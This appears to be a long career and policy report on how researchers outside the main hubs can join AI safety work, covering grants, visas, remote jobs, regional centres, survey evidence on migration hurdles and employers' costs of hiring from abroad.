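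The terms were less convenient in other ways. The fund paid monthly in arrears, so the university in this example would have to advance more than £10,000 a month. UK AISI expected projects to start within two weeks of the funding agreement, too soon to recruit postdocs. And the agreement ended if the lead applicant changed university, so she would have to stay with her current employer until the project finished.

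The first awards from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* went to 60 projects in eight countries, including some at foreign institutions, according to an announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory. The announcement also promised a second round in the summer. But by August 2026, the project's page listed applications as closed and described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

UK AISI also launched a Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in any country. The latest event listed for the fund on UK AISI's *Grants* page is from June 2025, so applicants should check that the fund is still open before writing a proposal.

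Coefficient Giving has supported researchers in more varied positions. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, accepted individuals and organisations worldwide and expressly included people working independently. A funder that supports independent researchers presumably pays their living costs, but a professor should confirm that her own salary is an eligible expense. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, listed eligibility criteria with each research area, so applicants had to check those for their own topic.

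Coefficient Giving's grants vary in size. University at Albany's *Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a summary of another of the funder's calls, lists grants of $100,000 to $1 million for a new hire or a larger research programme. That call isn't mainly about AI safety, but the summary also gives Coefficient Giving's policy of limiting indirect costs to 10%.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has the same limit. It partly funded the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call open worldwide to individuals, universities and nonprofits until August 2026. Projects could last one or two years, with one tier for exploratory work and another for more ambitious collaborations. The call's subject is how AI systems behave when many of them operate together, which is close to the theory the São Paulo professor wants to work on.

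A 10% limit on overheads can cause problems with the researcher's home university. On the £161,500 of direct costs in her example, the university would receive £16,150 for overheads, compared with £28,500 under UK AISI's rule. Some universities refuse grants that don't cover their usual overheads, so she should ask her research office whether it would accept the limit before she writes the proposal.

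All the calls here with a known deadline had closed by the end of November 2026, but a professor can have a short proposal and an approved budget ready before the next one opens. Applying may help her even if she doesn't win funding, because a safety researcher may get to know her work. Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project, for example, spent about three weeks refining their proposals with a researcher at UK AISI.

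### Visits, sabbaticals and fellowships

A professor can visit for a few weeks or months to meet people without relocating. The immigration status she needs depends on who pays her and what she does there. The rules below are as of 2025.

| Visit | Usual status | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings or a conference in the United States | Business visitor | No ordinary work for an American employer |
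| Lectures at an American university or research nonprofit | Business visitor | Fee allowed for visits of up to nine days, at no more than five institutions in six months |
| Sabbatical at an American university | J-1 | Needs an approved host, and some visitors must later go home for two years |
| Sabbatical in Britain | Academic visitor | Own research for up to 12 months, with a visa needed beyond six |
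| Hosted fellowship in Britain | Government Authorised Exchange visa | Needs an approved sponsor; up to 12 or 24 months |
| Summer at a Canadian public university | Visitor without a work permit | 120 days, once a year |

A professor on a J-1 visa could spend her sabbatical at the University of California, Berkeley, and talk to nearby nonprofits, but she couldn't simply take a second job at one of them.

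Even applying for a job can raise an immigration problem. METR usually holds an in-person trial of about two days and pays for it only where visa and other restrictions allow. 80,000 Hours also pays for its multi-day assessment only if candidates have the right to work where they take it. Candidates from abroad should settle their immigration status with the employer before booking a flight.

Some fellowships don't require a visa. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Apart Research* page listed a remote fellowship open worldwide to people at several levels of experience. The Timaeus programme looks more suitable for tenured faculty because it was designed for people who keep their jobs.

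### Research centres closer to home

Many AI safety groups outside the main hubs run courses, mentor students or provide desks. They can offer a professor good company, but few can employ her. Details of institutions here are from 2025, except those from later advertisements, which are dated.

Montreal has the most jobs for established researchers. LawZero hires scientists directly, while most professors at Mila hold posts at a university such as the Université de Montréal or McGill, so joining Mila usually requires getting a faculty job first.

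FAR.AI employs people directly in Singapore and will sponsor their visas. The July 2026 post for a research lead can be based there. The government's AI safety institute is part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which employs academic staff. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is mainly a place to meet and work.

China has large research institutions with safety teams, including the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI had one open role on 80,000 Hours' list in November 2026. Working for a state-backed Chinese employer might affect a foreigner's later security vetting in Britain or the United States.

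India's government safety institute works largely through universities and other partners, so a senior researcher would normally need a post at one of them. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras has a centre for responsible AI, though much of its work is about fairness and everyday uses of AI more than catastrophic risks.

In Africa, the University of Cape Town hosts an AI safety hub, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi researches AI governance and runs fellowships. Neither regularly has openings for professors. Latin America has training and mentoring programmes in Buenos Aires, but no dedicated centre in the region seems to recruit senior safety researchers regularly. The São Paulo professor may have to start a group in her own department, though she could then choose its subject.

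### What distance costs

Access to unreleased models is the hardest thing to get when working from home. METR has begun sending researchers into frontier labs, for up to several weeks at a time, to investigate incidents and test how well the labs monitor their AI agents, and this work has to happen where the company permits it. But remote staff aren't always excluded from early access. FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and also hires worldwide, so candidates may want to ask whether people outside its offices can join that work.

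Computing power is easier to supply remotely. Researchers in Berkeley also connect to their computers over the internet, and the usual obstacle for a university professor is paying for them. The Alignment Project could provide cloud computing credits along with its grants, and FAR.AI manages a cluster for its staff.

Informal discussion and hiring contacts are harder to arrange for remote researchers. Remote employers try to make up for this with in-person meetings. Epoch AI holds three retreats a year and Timaeus holds two. These retreats still provide much less contact than sharing an office, and mostly with a researcher's own colleagues.

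The largest study of distance and research, *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), suggests that working apart does hinder research. Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They found that teams spread across several cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, across all fields, periods and team sizes. Distant colleagues tended to work together on late-stage technical tasks, and were less likely to conceive the idea and design the research together.

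Lin and colleagues measured breakthroughs by citation patterns and didn't randomly assign teams to work remotely. People may accept distant collaborators for routine work but keep their boldest ideas for nearby colleagues. The study also compares remote teams with local ones, but a professor in São Paulo may have no local safety team to join, so her alternative to distant collaborators could be working alone.

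In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Brucks and Levav assigned pairs of people to work together in person or by video, so the results did not depend on who chooses to work remotely. They ran the experiment first in a laboratory and then among engineers in five countries. Video pairs produced fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing the best one. Short sessions on product ideas differ greatly from a two-year research project, but the result is consistent with the larger study, in which distance did the most harm at the beginning.

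This suggests that a researcher with a limited travel budget could spend it on meeting her collaborators while a project is still vague. They can work out the main questions together, and she can then do the agreed work from home. Theory, interpretability on public models and well-defined data analysis are probably least affected by distance.

AI tools may make it easier to work away from a large team. Timaeus reports that its AI assistants already do much of the calculating and coding, while its researchers focus on directing and checking them. It compares this to supervising graduate students, which most professors do daily. If that is right, a professor who doesn't relocate may need fewer junior colleagues to carry out her ideas, though she would still need other experts to challenge them.

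### Choosing among the options

A researcher can test these options by writing down the project she most wants to finish in the next two years and listing what it requires that she can't get at home.

| What is missing | Best option to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | A job near a lab or evaluator | Which models she could actually test |
| A salary and a team | Remote employment | Contract type, benefits and working hours |
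| Time away from teaching | A grant at her university | Whether it covers her salary and whether her department will release her |
| People to develop ideas with | A sabbatical or repeated visits | Immigration status and who pays |
| Nothing essential | Starting in her current post | Who in the field will read the results |

When a researcher lacks several things, the choice of arrangement should depend on the one whose absence would stop the project. An evaluator who needs early access to frontier models gains little from a grant that gives her more free time in Amsterdam. The São Paulo professor mainly lacks time and colleagues. She could apply to the Timaeus programme, spend a term in Berkeley or Montreal, and look for a grant to reduce her teaching, without leaving her post or making her partner leave a legal practice.

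After a year or two of published safety research, she would no longer be a newcomer, and FAR.AI's research lead job might be open to her. She could then do it from São Paulo, or decide that the work was worth moving for. If the work didn't suit her, she would still have her professorship.

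## Checking which senior researchers are screened out

Working from home lets some researchers avoid most of these hurdles, but many safety jobs still require a move. Many of the people who could do those jobs face more than one hurdle. The number of researchers the field loses depends on how strong each hurdle is and on whether the hurdles stop the same people.

### How hurdles combine

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers abroad would do the work well and want to do it, and that pay, visas and family each stop half of them. If the hurdles are independent, meaning failing one makes a person no more likely to fail another, 50 people get past pay, 25 of those get past visas, and about 12 get past all three. If the hurdles all stop the same 50 people, the other 50 get through.

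The overlap also determines how many more researchers removing one hurdle would let through. If the hurdles are independent, abolishing visas would double the number from about 12 to 25. If they all stop the same 50 people, abolishing visas would help nobody, because pay and family would still stop them. A government could then relax its rules, see no new researchers arrive, and wrongly conclude that visas had never mattered.

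In the independent case, about 87 of the 100 are lost. Roughly 37 of them fail one hurdle, another 37 fail two, and 12 fail all three. Removing only one hurdle for each person would still leave more than half of those lost stuck.

Employers can also misjudge how strong each hurdle is because of the order in which they check them. If visas, family and pay each stop half of the candidates who reach that stage, an employer that starts with 100 candidates and checks visas first, then discusses family, then negotiates pay would record 50 losses to visas, 25 to family and about 12 to pay.

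Real hurdles probably overlap in part, some because of the law and some because of age and birthplace. For example, an O-1A visa admits a researcher but bars her partner from working. An Indian-born father of two teenagers may face a long green-card queue, a partner who can't work and children who turn 21 before the queue ends, while a single Canadian may face none of these. This overlap would leave more than 12 people out of 100, but it would also make the people screened out harder to help.

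### Five researchers

The five people below are invented. The rules and salaries are the ones given earlier, as of the dates stated there. A hurdle "binds" if removing it alone would let the researcher take the job they want.

| Researcher | Pay | Place | Permission | Household | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician in India | Fine | Would move | Probably fine | Binds | London, or remote theory work |
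| Iranian-born neuroscientist in Germany | Fine | Would move | Binds in the US | Fine | London, or remote work from Germany |
| Chinese statistician in Singapore | Fine | Would move | Vetting binds | Fine | Work outside government in Singapore |
| Brazilian physicist caring for a parent | Fine | Can't move | Probably fine | Binds | Remote work, or a grant at home |
| British professor near London | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Most research posts in London |

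The mathematician has tenure in Bengaluru, a husband who is a structural engineer, and an offer of $250,000 from a nonprofit in Berkeley. The offer is above her break-even salary of about $195,000, which assumes he can't work there, so the family would be better off financially. But the household formula counts only his lost pay, and he doesn't want to stop working as an engineer at 47. He could return to work sooner if she came on an H-1B, with a green-card petition already approved, instead of an O-1A.

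In London, her husband could work from the first day. On the earlier assumptions, a £130,000 salary at UK AISI would leave the family only about £2,000 a year more to spend than in Bengaluru, before any rise in his pay. She would be giving up a permanent post for little extra money, though the British pension is much better. With a remote job at Timaeus, she could keep the house and he could keep his clients.

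The neuroscientist runs a laboratory in Germany and has only an Iranian passport. Under the American rules of January 2026 he could get almost no type of visa, so his salary and research record make no difference to an employer in Berkeley. A German passport might change that, but he would need to ask a lawyer how consulates and USCIS treat dual nationals. Britain's Global Talent visa has no general nationality limit, and he could apply for the UK AISI posts that are open to everyone. He could also stay in Germany and look for a remote post like the one at Apollo Research.

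The statistician is a Chinese citizen who wants to test frontier models for a government. He could plausibly get a visa for the United States or Britain, but citizenship and vetting rules would keep him out of most of these jobs. If he would accept similar work outside government, he could try FAR.AI in Singapore, though he would first need some published safety research. He should also ask whether his nationality would limit which unreleased models he could test.

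The physicist is 52, single and the only child of a mother with dementia. He could realistically get an O-1A visa, and a salary in Berkeley would be several times what he earns in Recife, but he can't bring his mother and wouldn't leave her for any plausible raise. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, recommends that governments define "family" more broadly for visas and admit long-term caregivers. This might help some families, but even with a visa, moving to a new country could be very hard on his mother. A remote job at Timaeus might let him do the work he is best at without moving.

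The British professor teaches computer science in Guildford and earns £85,000. She could commute to UK AISI, earn perhaps £130,000 and meet the usual residence requirements for vetting. None of the four hurdles stops her, so if she hasn't joined, the reason must be something else. Perhaps nobody in the field knows her, she has never heard of the institute, or she likes the job she has. Those reasons could apply equally to the other four researchers.

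An American employer would count the first four as people it couldn't hire. The field might lose none of them if they hear about the other options and somebody makes them an offer. So it matters whether a figure for "lost talent" refers to one employer, one country or the whole field. I chose these cases to differ from one another, so they don't show how common each is.

### The 2021 survey of AI researchers

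The best-known survey on this subject, *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), covered people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) completed the survey in September and October 2019.

Among respondents living in the United States, 69% said that visa and immigration problems facing foreign researchers or students were a serious problem for high-quality AI research in their country of residence. The share was 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada, and between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

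The American figure is fairly reliable because 209 respondents lived in the United States. The British figure is based on 54 people and the Canadian one on 22. The Canadian figure of 29% therefore represents about six people and could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

The question also asked people about their country rather than themselves, so a US citizen who had watched a colleague wait months for a visa could say yes. The researchers most affected by the rules, those who never got into the United States, couldn't answer for it. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a fuller report on the same survey, acknowledges that researchers elsewhere may instead have complained less because there was less demand for AI researchers there, and so less need for immigrants.

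When asked what mattered in their own decisions about moving, respondents gave immigration a smaller role.

| Factor in deciding whether to move | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives, at the destination | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

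The last figure is low partly because many respondents were citizens of the country they lived in and had no such difficulties. The figure was about 40% among people in the United States who earned their first degree elsewhere, which is a rough sign that they weren't citizens.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite a survey by Catherine Aiken and others of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Among those who had left the US, 58% said jobs abroad were highly relevant to the decision, 57% said family and friends were, and 33% said the US immigration system was. Yet 60% of the non-citizens who stayed had had significant problems with that system. People evidently put up with serious visa trouble when they want a job badly enough.

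Both surveys are old, and neither covers theorists in mathematics departments, philosophers or lawyers. Zwetsloot and colleagues included students as well as professors, and most respondents lived in North America or Western Europe, with few in Asia. Their survey is good evidence that visas were already a common complaint among AI researchers in America before the rules got stricter, but it can't show how many people the rules kept out, in 2019 or now.

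### Newer surveys and migration data

The nearest thing to a count of offers declined because of immigration rules comes from medical research. ITIF (2026), an innovation policy think tank, summarises a survey by the news site STAT of 1,000 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). 14% said immigration policies had forced scientists, students or postdocs to turn down offers to work in NIH-funded laboratories. This is a share of the researchers surveyed rather than of offers, so a laboratory that made twenty offers and lost one student would count the same as one that lost everyone it tried to hire.

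AAU, which represents leading American research universities, cites a March 2025 poll by Nature's newsroom in which more than 75% of roughly 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the United States. People who are angry about funding cuts are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move requires no commitment. In the STAT survey, 13% said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries because of funding changes.

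Data on where AI researchers live are less alarming for those already in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The 87, forty of whom were professors, had stayed despite pandemic travel bans, long visa delays and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed.

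Fewer top researchers may be moving to the United States. American institutions employed 59% of the top researchers sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 and 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Chinese companies and universities now offer work at the forefront of the field, so a researcher in Beijing has less reason to leave. The figures don't distinguish this effect from that of American visa rules.

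Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the "net flow" (arrivals minus departures) of leading AI authors and inventors. Its data exclude talent in China. The American figure, a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. In 2025 Britain had a small net gain (5.2), while Singapore (−2.6), Brazil (−3.6) and India (−16.9) had net losses.

In its summary of the report, Stanford HAI (2026) says that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. If that refers to the same data, the wording is misleading, because a net flow doesn't show how many scholars arrived. A net flow of 26 could mean 30 arrivals and 4 departures, or 1,000 arrivals and 974 departures, and these call for very different explanations.

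If the 80% fall in the last year belongs to the same series, the net flow had already dropped to about 130 the year before, so about two-thirds of the fall since 2022 happened before the visa changes of 2025. Those changes may have made the decline worse, but something else must have started it, perhaps the end of a hiring boom.

The evidence that the H-1B fee discouraged employers is stronger. BioSpace's *As H-1B visa changes keep coming, biopharmas adjust hiring approach* reports that registrations for the annual H-1B selection fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600. An immigration lawyer told BioSpace that many companies didn't register candidates because they expected to pay $100,000 for each one who was abroad. A court later blocked the fee, but too late for those companies to register anyone. A recruiter said his clients now had a "laser focus" on people already authorised to work in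 the US. A scientist abroad might never learn that a company had ruled her out for this reason.

The main argument against giving the fee much weight comes from the economist George Borjas. Business Standard's *$100,000 H-1B visa fee may have cost Trump govt $20 million* (2026) reports that, in his model, fees of $150,000 to $200,000 wouldn't greatly reduce employers' demand. He estimates that H-1B workers earn about 16% less than comparable Americans, which saves an employer close to $100,000 over six years. Applicants also far outnumber the places under the quota, so if he is right, a fee changes who gets the places more than how many people come.

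This argument doesn't apply well to safety nonprofits. They are mostly outside the quota, so no queue of other applicants is waiting to replace a researcher whose employer can't pay. Borjas himself found that petitions outside the quota for people abroad fell after the fee began.

Some universities have also closed the H-1B route for reasons unrelated to the fee. According to The Scientist's *H-1B Visa Restrictions Will Hurt America’s Research Potential, Experts Say* (2026), Texas froze new H-1B applications for state-funded positions in January 2026, and Florida did the same at its public universities in March. A professor abroad who wants to do safety research at one of these universities would need a different visa, such as an O-1A.

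A researcher who loses her visa can sometimes keep her job by working from abroad. The Spokesman-Review's *Fewer US companies are willing to hire foreign grads* (2026) reports on a survey of companies that recruit business graduates. Only 29% were open to hiring foreigners in 2026, down from 55% in 2022, but a quarter of the recruiters still planned to hire foreign workers and base them in overseas offices. A frontier lab with a London office could do this for a researcher, while a nonprofit whose only office is in Berkeley would have to let her work remotely.

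### If rules exclude talent, why are there so many foreigners?

The United States appears to let in many foreign AI researchers. In the 2019 data that Sheehan and Zhuang used, only 31% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, and 27% had earned theirs in China. By 2022 the share with first degrees from China was 38%, according to the Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

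These figures are strong evidence against the claim that immigration rules make American AI research inaccessible to foreigners, but weak evidence about how many people the rules exclude, because they count only those who got in. For example, if 690 of 1,000 researchers in the United States are foreign, the foreign share is 69% even if the rules kept out another 690 who were just as good, which would be half of all the foreigners who wanted to come.

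The foreign share also reflects the many researchers who came as doctoral students and stayed, a route that a senior researcher has usually missed. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, around 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates have historically stayed long term. A 24-year-old can spend five years on a student visa, build up American references and publications, and look for a job from inside the country. We can infer little from the success of this group about the chances of the mathematician in Bengaluru, who did her doctorate in India and has to arrange everything from abroad, for her husband as well as herself.

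It would be more useful to know how old these foreigners were when they arrived. If almost nobody came after 40, visas and families might be stopping older people, employers might not be recruiting them, or they might not want to come.

### What AI safety's own records can tell us

The evidence above is about AI researchers or scientists in general, and there is less evidence about AI safety itself. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives no breakdown of applicants, fellows or staff by nationality, and doesn't include one in its list of information that organisations should publish. The list does include a reliable count of the people who work full-time in the field, which is needed before a breakdown by nationality.

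The evidence she does report suggests that selection stops far more people than visas do, at least at the junior level. By her own unpublished count, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a fellowship accepted 30 of 1,000 applicants and ten of those 30 couldn't get visas, it would lose ten people to visas after rejecting 970. The programme could probably fill the ten places from its many near misses, so its final headcount would look normal.

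Senior posts are different because there may be no runner-up who is nearly as good. If a nonprofit finds one person who can lead its research and she can't get a visa, it may end up with nobody, or with someone much less suitable. The same visa refusal therefore harms the field much more at senior level. Some fellowships also leave places unfilled, so even a fellow who can't come isn't always replaced.

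The lack of organisations tagged for Asia, Africa or Latin America on the 80,000 Hours list is consistent with exclusion but doesn't prove it. A commenter on Zurek's review wrote that the very few opportunities open to people worldwide are for technical researchers. If that is right, a senior policy scholar in Nairobi has fewer options than a machine-learning professor there. The comment is one person's impression, but it would be easy to check by going through a year of advertisements.

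### Explanations that have nothing to do with visas

A check on whether few senior foreigners work in AI safety should also cover senior British academics without connections, like the professor in Guildford. If few of them work in it either, the main obstacle may be something that both groups face.

A lack of personal contacts is the most likely reason senior researchers are screened out, since hiring managers rely on contacts and very few professors in other fields have any. Zurek reports that a fellowship brought her to the Bay Area and helped her build connections, and says she can't imagine entering her line of work without a similar opportunity. She organises programmes and doesn't do research, but researchers probably face a similar difficulty. The effect of contacts is also hard to separate from that of location and visas. A professor in London can go to an evening seminar at LISA,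 whereas one in Recife needs a plane ticket and perhaps a visa to meet the same people.

Many professors may not know these jobs exist. Zurek thinks the field reaches students well through university groups but has nothing on that scale for experienced people, although several organisations give them career advice. This would affect both British and Brazilian professors, though a British professor is more likely to have a colleague who has joined the field.

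Some senior researchers are also missing because they are a poor fit for the work, and employers are right to care about that. A senior mathematician may have no interest in running experiments, which most advertised posts involve. If an employer would reject her even if she lived nearby and needed no visa, immigration hurdles don't explain why she was screened out.

Lastly, people may prefer to stay where they are. In the 2019 survey, 58% of those living outside the United States thought there was more than a one-in-four chance that they would move there within three years. Many of the others presumably thought a move unlikely. Having good students and a house near her parents can be enough to keep a professor where she is.

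But a hurdle can cause a preference. In October 2025, a physics professor in the United States who is from India told Physics Today that many students were still coming from India, but that their parents were scared and didn't want them to go. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. If the statistician in Singapore says he would rather not live in America, he may dislike the food, or he may expect a border officer to search his laptop. His absence would count as a loss caused by policy only in the second case.

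Employers' preferences can hide a hurdle in the same way. Another professor told Physics Today that if someone can't come, you should "take someone local, even if you sacrifice quality", because the grant has deadlines. The rejected candidate would probably hear only that someone else got the place.

I suspect that a lack of contacts and awareness keeps more senior researchers out of AI safety than visas do, because it affects almost everyone outside the field, including people who already live near the jobs. For researchers who already have an offer, visas and family probably matter more. I'm not confident in this view, since it rests on interviews and on reasoning about which researchers face which obstacles.

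### The data that would measure the loss

Employers and fellowships could use records they mostly have already to see which senior researchers are screened out. They could compare the mix of candidates at each stage of hiring by country of residence, citizenship, career stage and need for visa sponsorship.

| Where people who need sponsorship drop out | Likely reasons |
|---|---|
| Before applying | Not aware of the job, not interested, or expecting visa or family trouble |
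| Between application and offer | Poor fit, no contacts, or an employer reluctant to sponsor |
| Between offer and first day | Pay, visa refusal or delay, or family |
| In the first three years | Visa renewal, a partner without work, or children |

For example, if people who need sponsorship make up 40% of applicants, 40% of those who get offers and 20% of those who start, something is stopping them after the offer. If they make up 40% of applicants but only 10% of those who get offers, the employer should check its own selection process before it blames the immigration system.

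For each declined offer, the employer should ask the candidate for every reason that applied, and then which single change would have led them to accept. The answers show how much the hurdles overlap and which one was decisive, though some candidates will say that no single change would have been enough. Candidates may be more honest with an outsider than with a manager they hope to work for later.

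A single employer makes too few senior offers to measure reliably how often hurdles such as visas prevent a hire. If a nonprofit makes 20 offers and loses two to visa problems, its true rate of loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If 15 similar employers pooled their records and found 30 such losses in 300 offers, the range would narrow to about 7% to 14%. Senior offers are rare, so it might take the whole field several years to collect 300.

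The court rulings on the H-1B fee also created something close to an experiment, because the fee for cap-exempt nonprofits hiring from abroad disappeared, returned and disappeared again within a few weeks of summer 2026. If nonprofits made more offers to people abroad when the fee was off, but no more to people already in the country, the fee would be the obvious cause. The comparison would probably understate the fee's effect, since employers who expected it to return may have limited their offers abroad even while it was off.

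None of this covers people who never applied. Studying them would require a survey of randomly chosen professors in mathematics, statistics, physics, law and other relevant subjects, including many outside North America and Europe. It would ask whether they had heard of AI safety jobs and would consider one. The survey could also describe a hypothetical job and randomly vary the salary (say, $200,000 or $350,000), whether the professor could work from home, and whether their partner would be allowed to work. Researchers could then compare how often people accept each version, without relying on anyone's account of their own motives. If professors in Bengaluru accept far more often when their partner may work, the field is losing potential applicants because of the bar on partners working. Professors who turn down every version probably don't want to do the work.

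## What employers and funders can do to lower the hurdles

An employer should find out what is stopping a researcher before it decides what to offer her. More money won't help if she can't get a visa, and getting her one won't help if her partner refuses to give up a career.

| Measure | Whom it helps most | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Higher salary | Families below their break-even salary | Visa rules and the partner's career |
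| Relocation stipend | Families short of cash for the move | Higher rent every year afterwards |
| Sponsorship and legal fees | Foreigners who can qualify for a visa | Nationality bans and vetting |
| Office in another country | People whom one country won't admit | The need to move |
| Paid trial stay | Researchers with no contacts in the field | Every hurdle after the offer |
| Help for partners | Two-career couples | Visas that bar the partner from working |
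| Remote post | People who can't move | Distance from colleagues and unreleased models |
| Regional centre | Researchers with no safety colleagues nearby | Dependence on continued funding |

### Relocation support, sponsorship and second offices

METR gives new staff a stipend for moving to the Bay Area. When it had about 20 staff, it also offered health and dental insurance for dependants and retained an immigration lawyer, according to METR's *Head of People* advertisement. It promised to make every effort to get a successful candidate into the United States, but warned it couldn't sponsor a visa for every role or person.

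In an advertisement from about late 2023, METR told researchers that it could "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa", and it was still using the same words in August 2026. The statement was still reasonable then because courts were blocking the $100,000 fee, but a candidate abroad should ask whether METR would pay the fee if it came back.

Apollo Research sponsors visas for its offices in London and San Francisco. Its *AI Security Researcher* advertisement offers relocation support and covers visa fees. According to its *We're hiring* page, Apollo also helps staff become permanent residents for some roles. An employer like this could hire the Iranian-born neuroscientist in London even though the United States won't admit him.

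A second office abroad can also help a researcher move to the United States later. Under the rules at the start of 2026, an employee who had worked for a related office abroad for at least a year could transfer on an L-1 visa if she was a manager or had specialised knowledge of the employer's work. The L-1 has no lottery, and her partner could work on arrival.

Hiring timetables can disadvantage foreigners. Apollo Research aims for new staff to start within three months of applying, but a British Global Talent visa can take about eleven weeks by itself, and a professor may have to give her university a term's notice. Apollo offers some flexibility over where people work while they relocate. The law firm Meltzer Hellrung suggests employing people abroad, as contractors or through an employer of record, while their H-1B petitions are pending, according to *US Courts Block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B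 Fee As Visa Approvals Resume*.

The United States taxes relocation stipends as pay, so they are often worth less than their face value. The Amsterdam family would spend $40,000 on moving to Berkeley. They would keep about 64 cents of each extra dollar, so the employer would have to pay about $62,500 to cover the move.

British employers can sometimes get public money for relocation. The UK Government's *AI Futures Grants*, which opened in February 2024, let universities, research institutes and small companies apply for up to £100,000 each. Apollo won a grant and was still offering this support in June 2025 in a job advert, *Evals Software Engineer (Infrastructure focus)*. But the scheme covered only early and mid-career researchers, and it repaid at most £10,000 per hire, according to the UK Government's *Job Opportunities* page. That is less than half the £21,174 the São Paulo family would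 pay up front.

A newer scheme from Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in British AI companies, covers the surcharge as well as visa and sponsorship fees. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page limits the scheme to companies the fund already supports, which excludes most safety nonprofits. The fund reimburses these costs only after the employee has started work, so someone still has to pay them up front. Employers should also check that the scheme has started.

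The Global Talent Fund suits senior academics better because host institutions can use it to pay visa and relocation costs for researchers and their families, according to the UK Government's *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world's best talent*. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) reports that the £54 million fund should bring up to 80 scientists to Britain. That is an average of £675,000 each, enough to pay for research staff as well as a move. Two of the recruits announced in January were computer scientists moving to Cambridge from Tokyo and Singapore.

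Employers can also make it easier for candidates they don't know to show what they can do. METR reimburses travel and lodging for its two-day trials. Apollo's published process, a take-home task and several interviews, takes about seven hours, which is easier for a busy professor to manage. But a few hours may not persuade a manager who has never met the candidate. For a senior post, the employer could pay for a month-long visit in which the candidate works on a real problem with the team. The employer would need a lawyer to choose the right visa.

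### What it costs to hire from abroad

A nonprofit should decide in advance whether it would pay the $100,000 H-1B fee for a candidate who can't get an O-1A. As of 30 November 2026, court orders prevented the government from collecting the fee, but USCIS intends to collect it if the courts lift them, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*. For a researcher paid $350,000, the fee equals about 29% of one year's pay. Spread over a three-year visa, it is about $33,000 a year, or just under 10% of pay.

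Suppose a nonprofit in Berkeley wants to employ the Amsterdam professor for three years. It could bring her to Berkeley on a salary of $350,000, employ her in London for £150,000 (the middle of the range Apollo Research advertised for a research post there in 2025), or have her work from Amsterdam for $220,000 (the middle of FAR.AI's range for a research lead). The table adds an assumed 20% to salary everywhere for taxes and benefits, and its legal, administrative and travel costs are also assumptions.

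| Cost to the employer over three years | Berkeley | London | Remote from Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1,050,000 | $595,000 | $660,000 |
| Taxes and benefits | $210,000 | $119,000 | $132,000 |
| Moving the family, including tax | $63,000 | $65,000 | None |
| Lawyers, filing and payroll services | $15,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Travel to see colleagues | None | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total without the H-1B fee** | **$1,338,000** | **$844,000** | **$882,000** |
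| **Total with the H-1B fee** | **$1,438,000** | **$844,000** | **$882,000** |

The fee adds about 7% to the cost of the Berkeley post. Employing her in London instead would save nearly $500,000, or about $165,000 a year. Apollo would keep most of a saving like this because it already has a London office, but a nonprofit that had to open an office for one person might spend the money on premises and accountants.

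A cheaper post is a good deal only if she gets nearly as much done there. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder values her work in Berkeley at $2 million over the three years. Without the fee, the remote post is better value unless distance reduces that figure by more than $456,000, or 23%. With the fee, the threshold rises to 28%. The fee therefore changes the best choice only if the loss would be between 23% and 28%, and how much she needs to be near the team matters far more.

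The nonprofit could also leave the post vacant until it finds someone local. On the same figures, her work is worth $667,000 a year and costs $420,000 in pay, taxes and benefits, so a year's vacancy loses about $247,000. Hiring from abroad adds $78,000 in moving and legal costs, which equals the loss from about four months of vacancy. With the fee, that rises to $178,000, or about nine months' loss. An employer that expects to find an equally good local candidate within three months should wait. One that has already searched for a year should probably pay the fee, provided it expects her to stay, because if she left after a year, the whole fee would have gone toward that one year's work.

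Many small nonprofits can't spare $100,000, so a funder could promise to pay the fee for them if it returns. A shared pool among nonprofits would work less well, because they would all owe the fee at the same time. If 20 nonprofits each had one hire waiting, the pool would need $2 million immediately.

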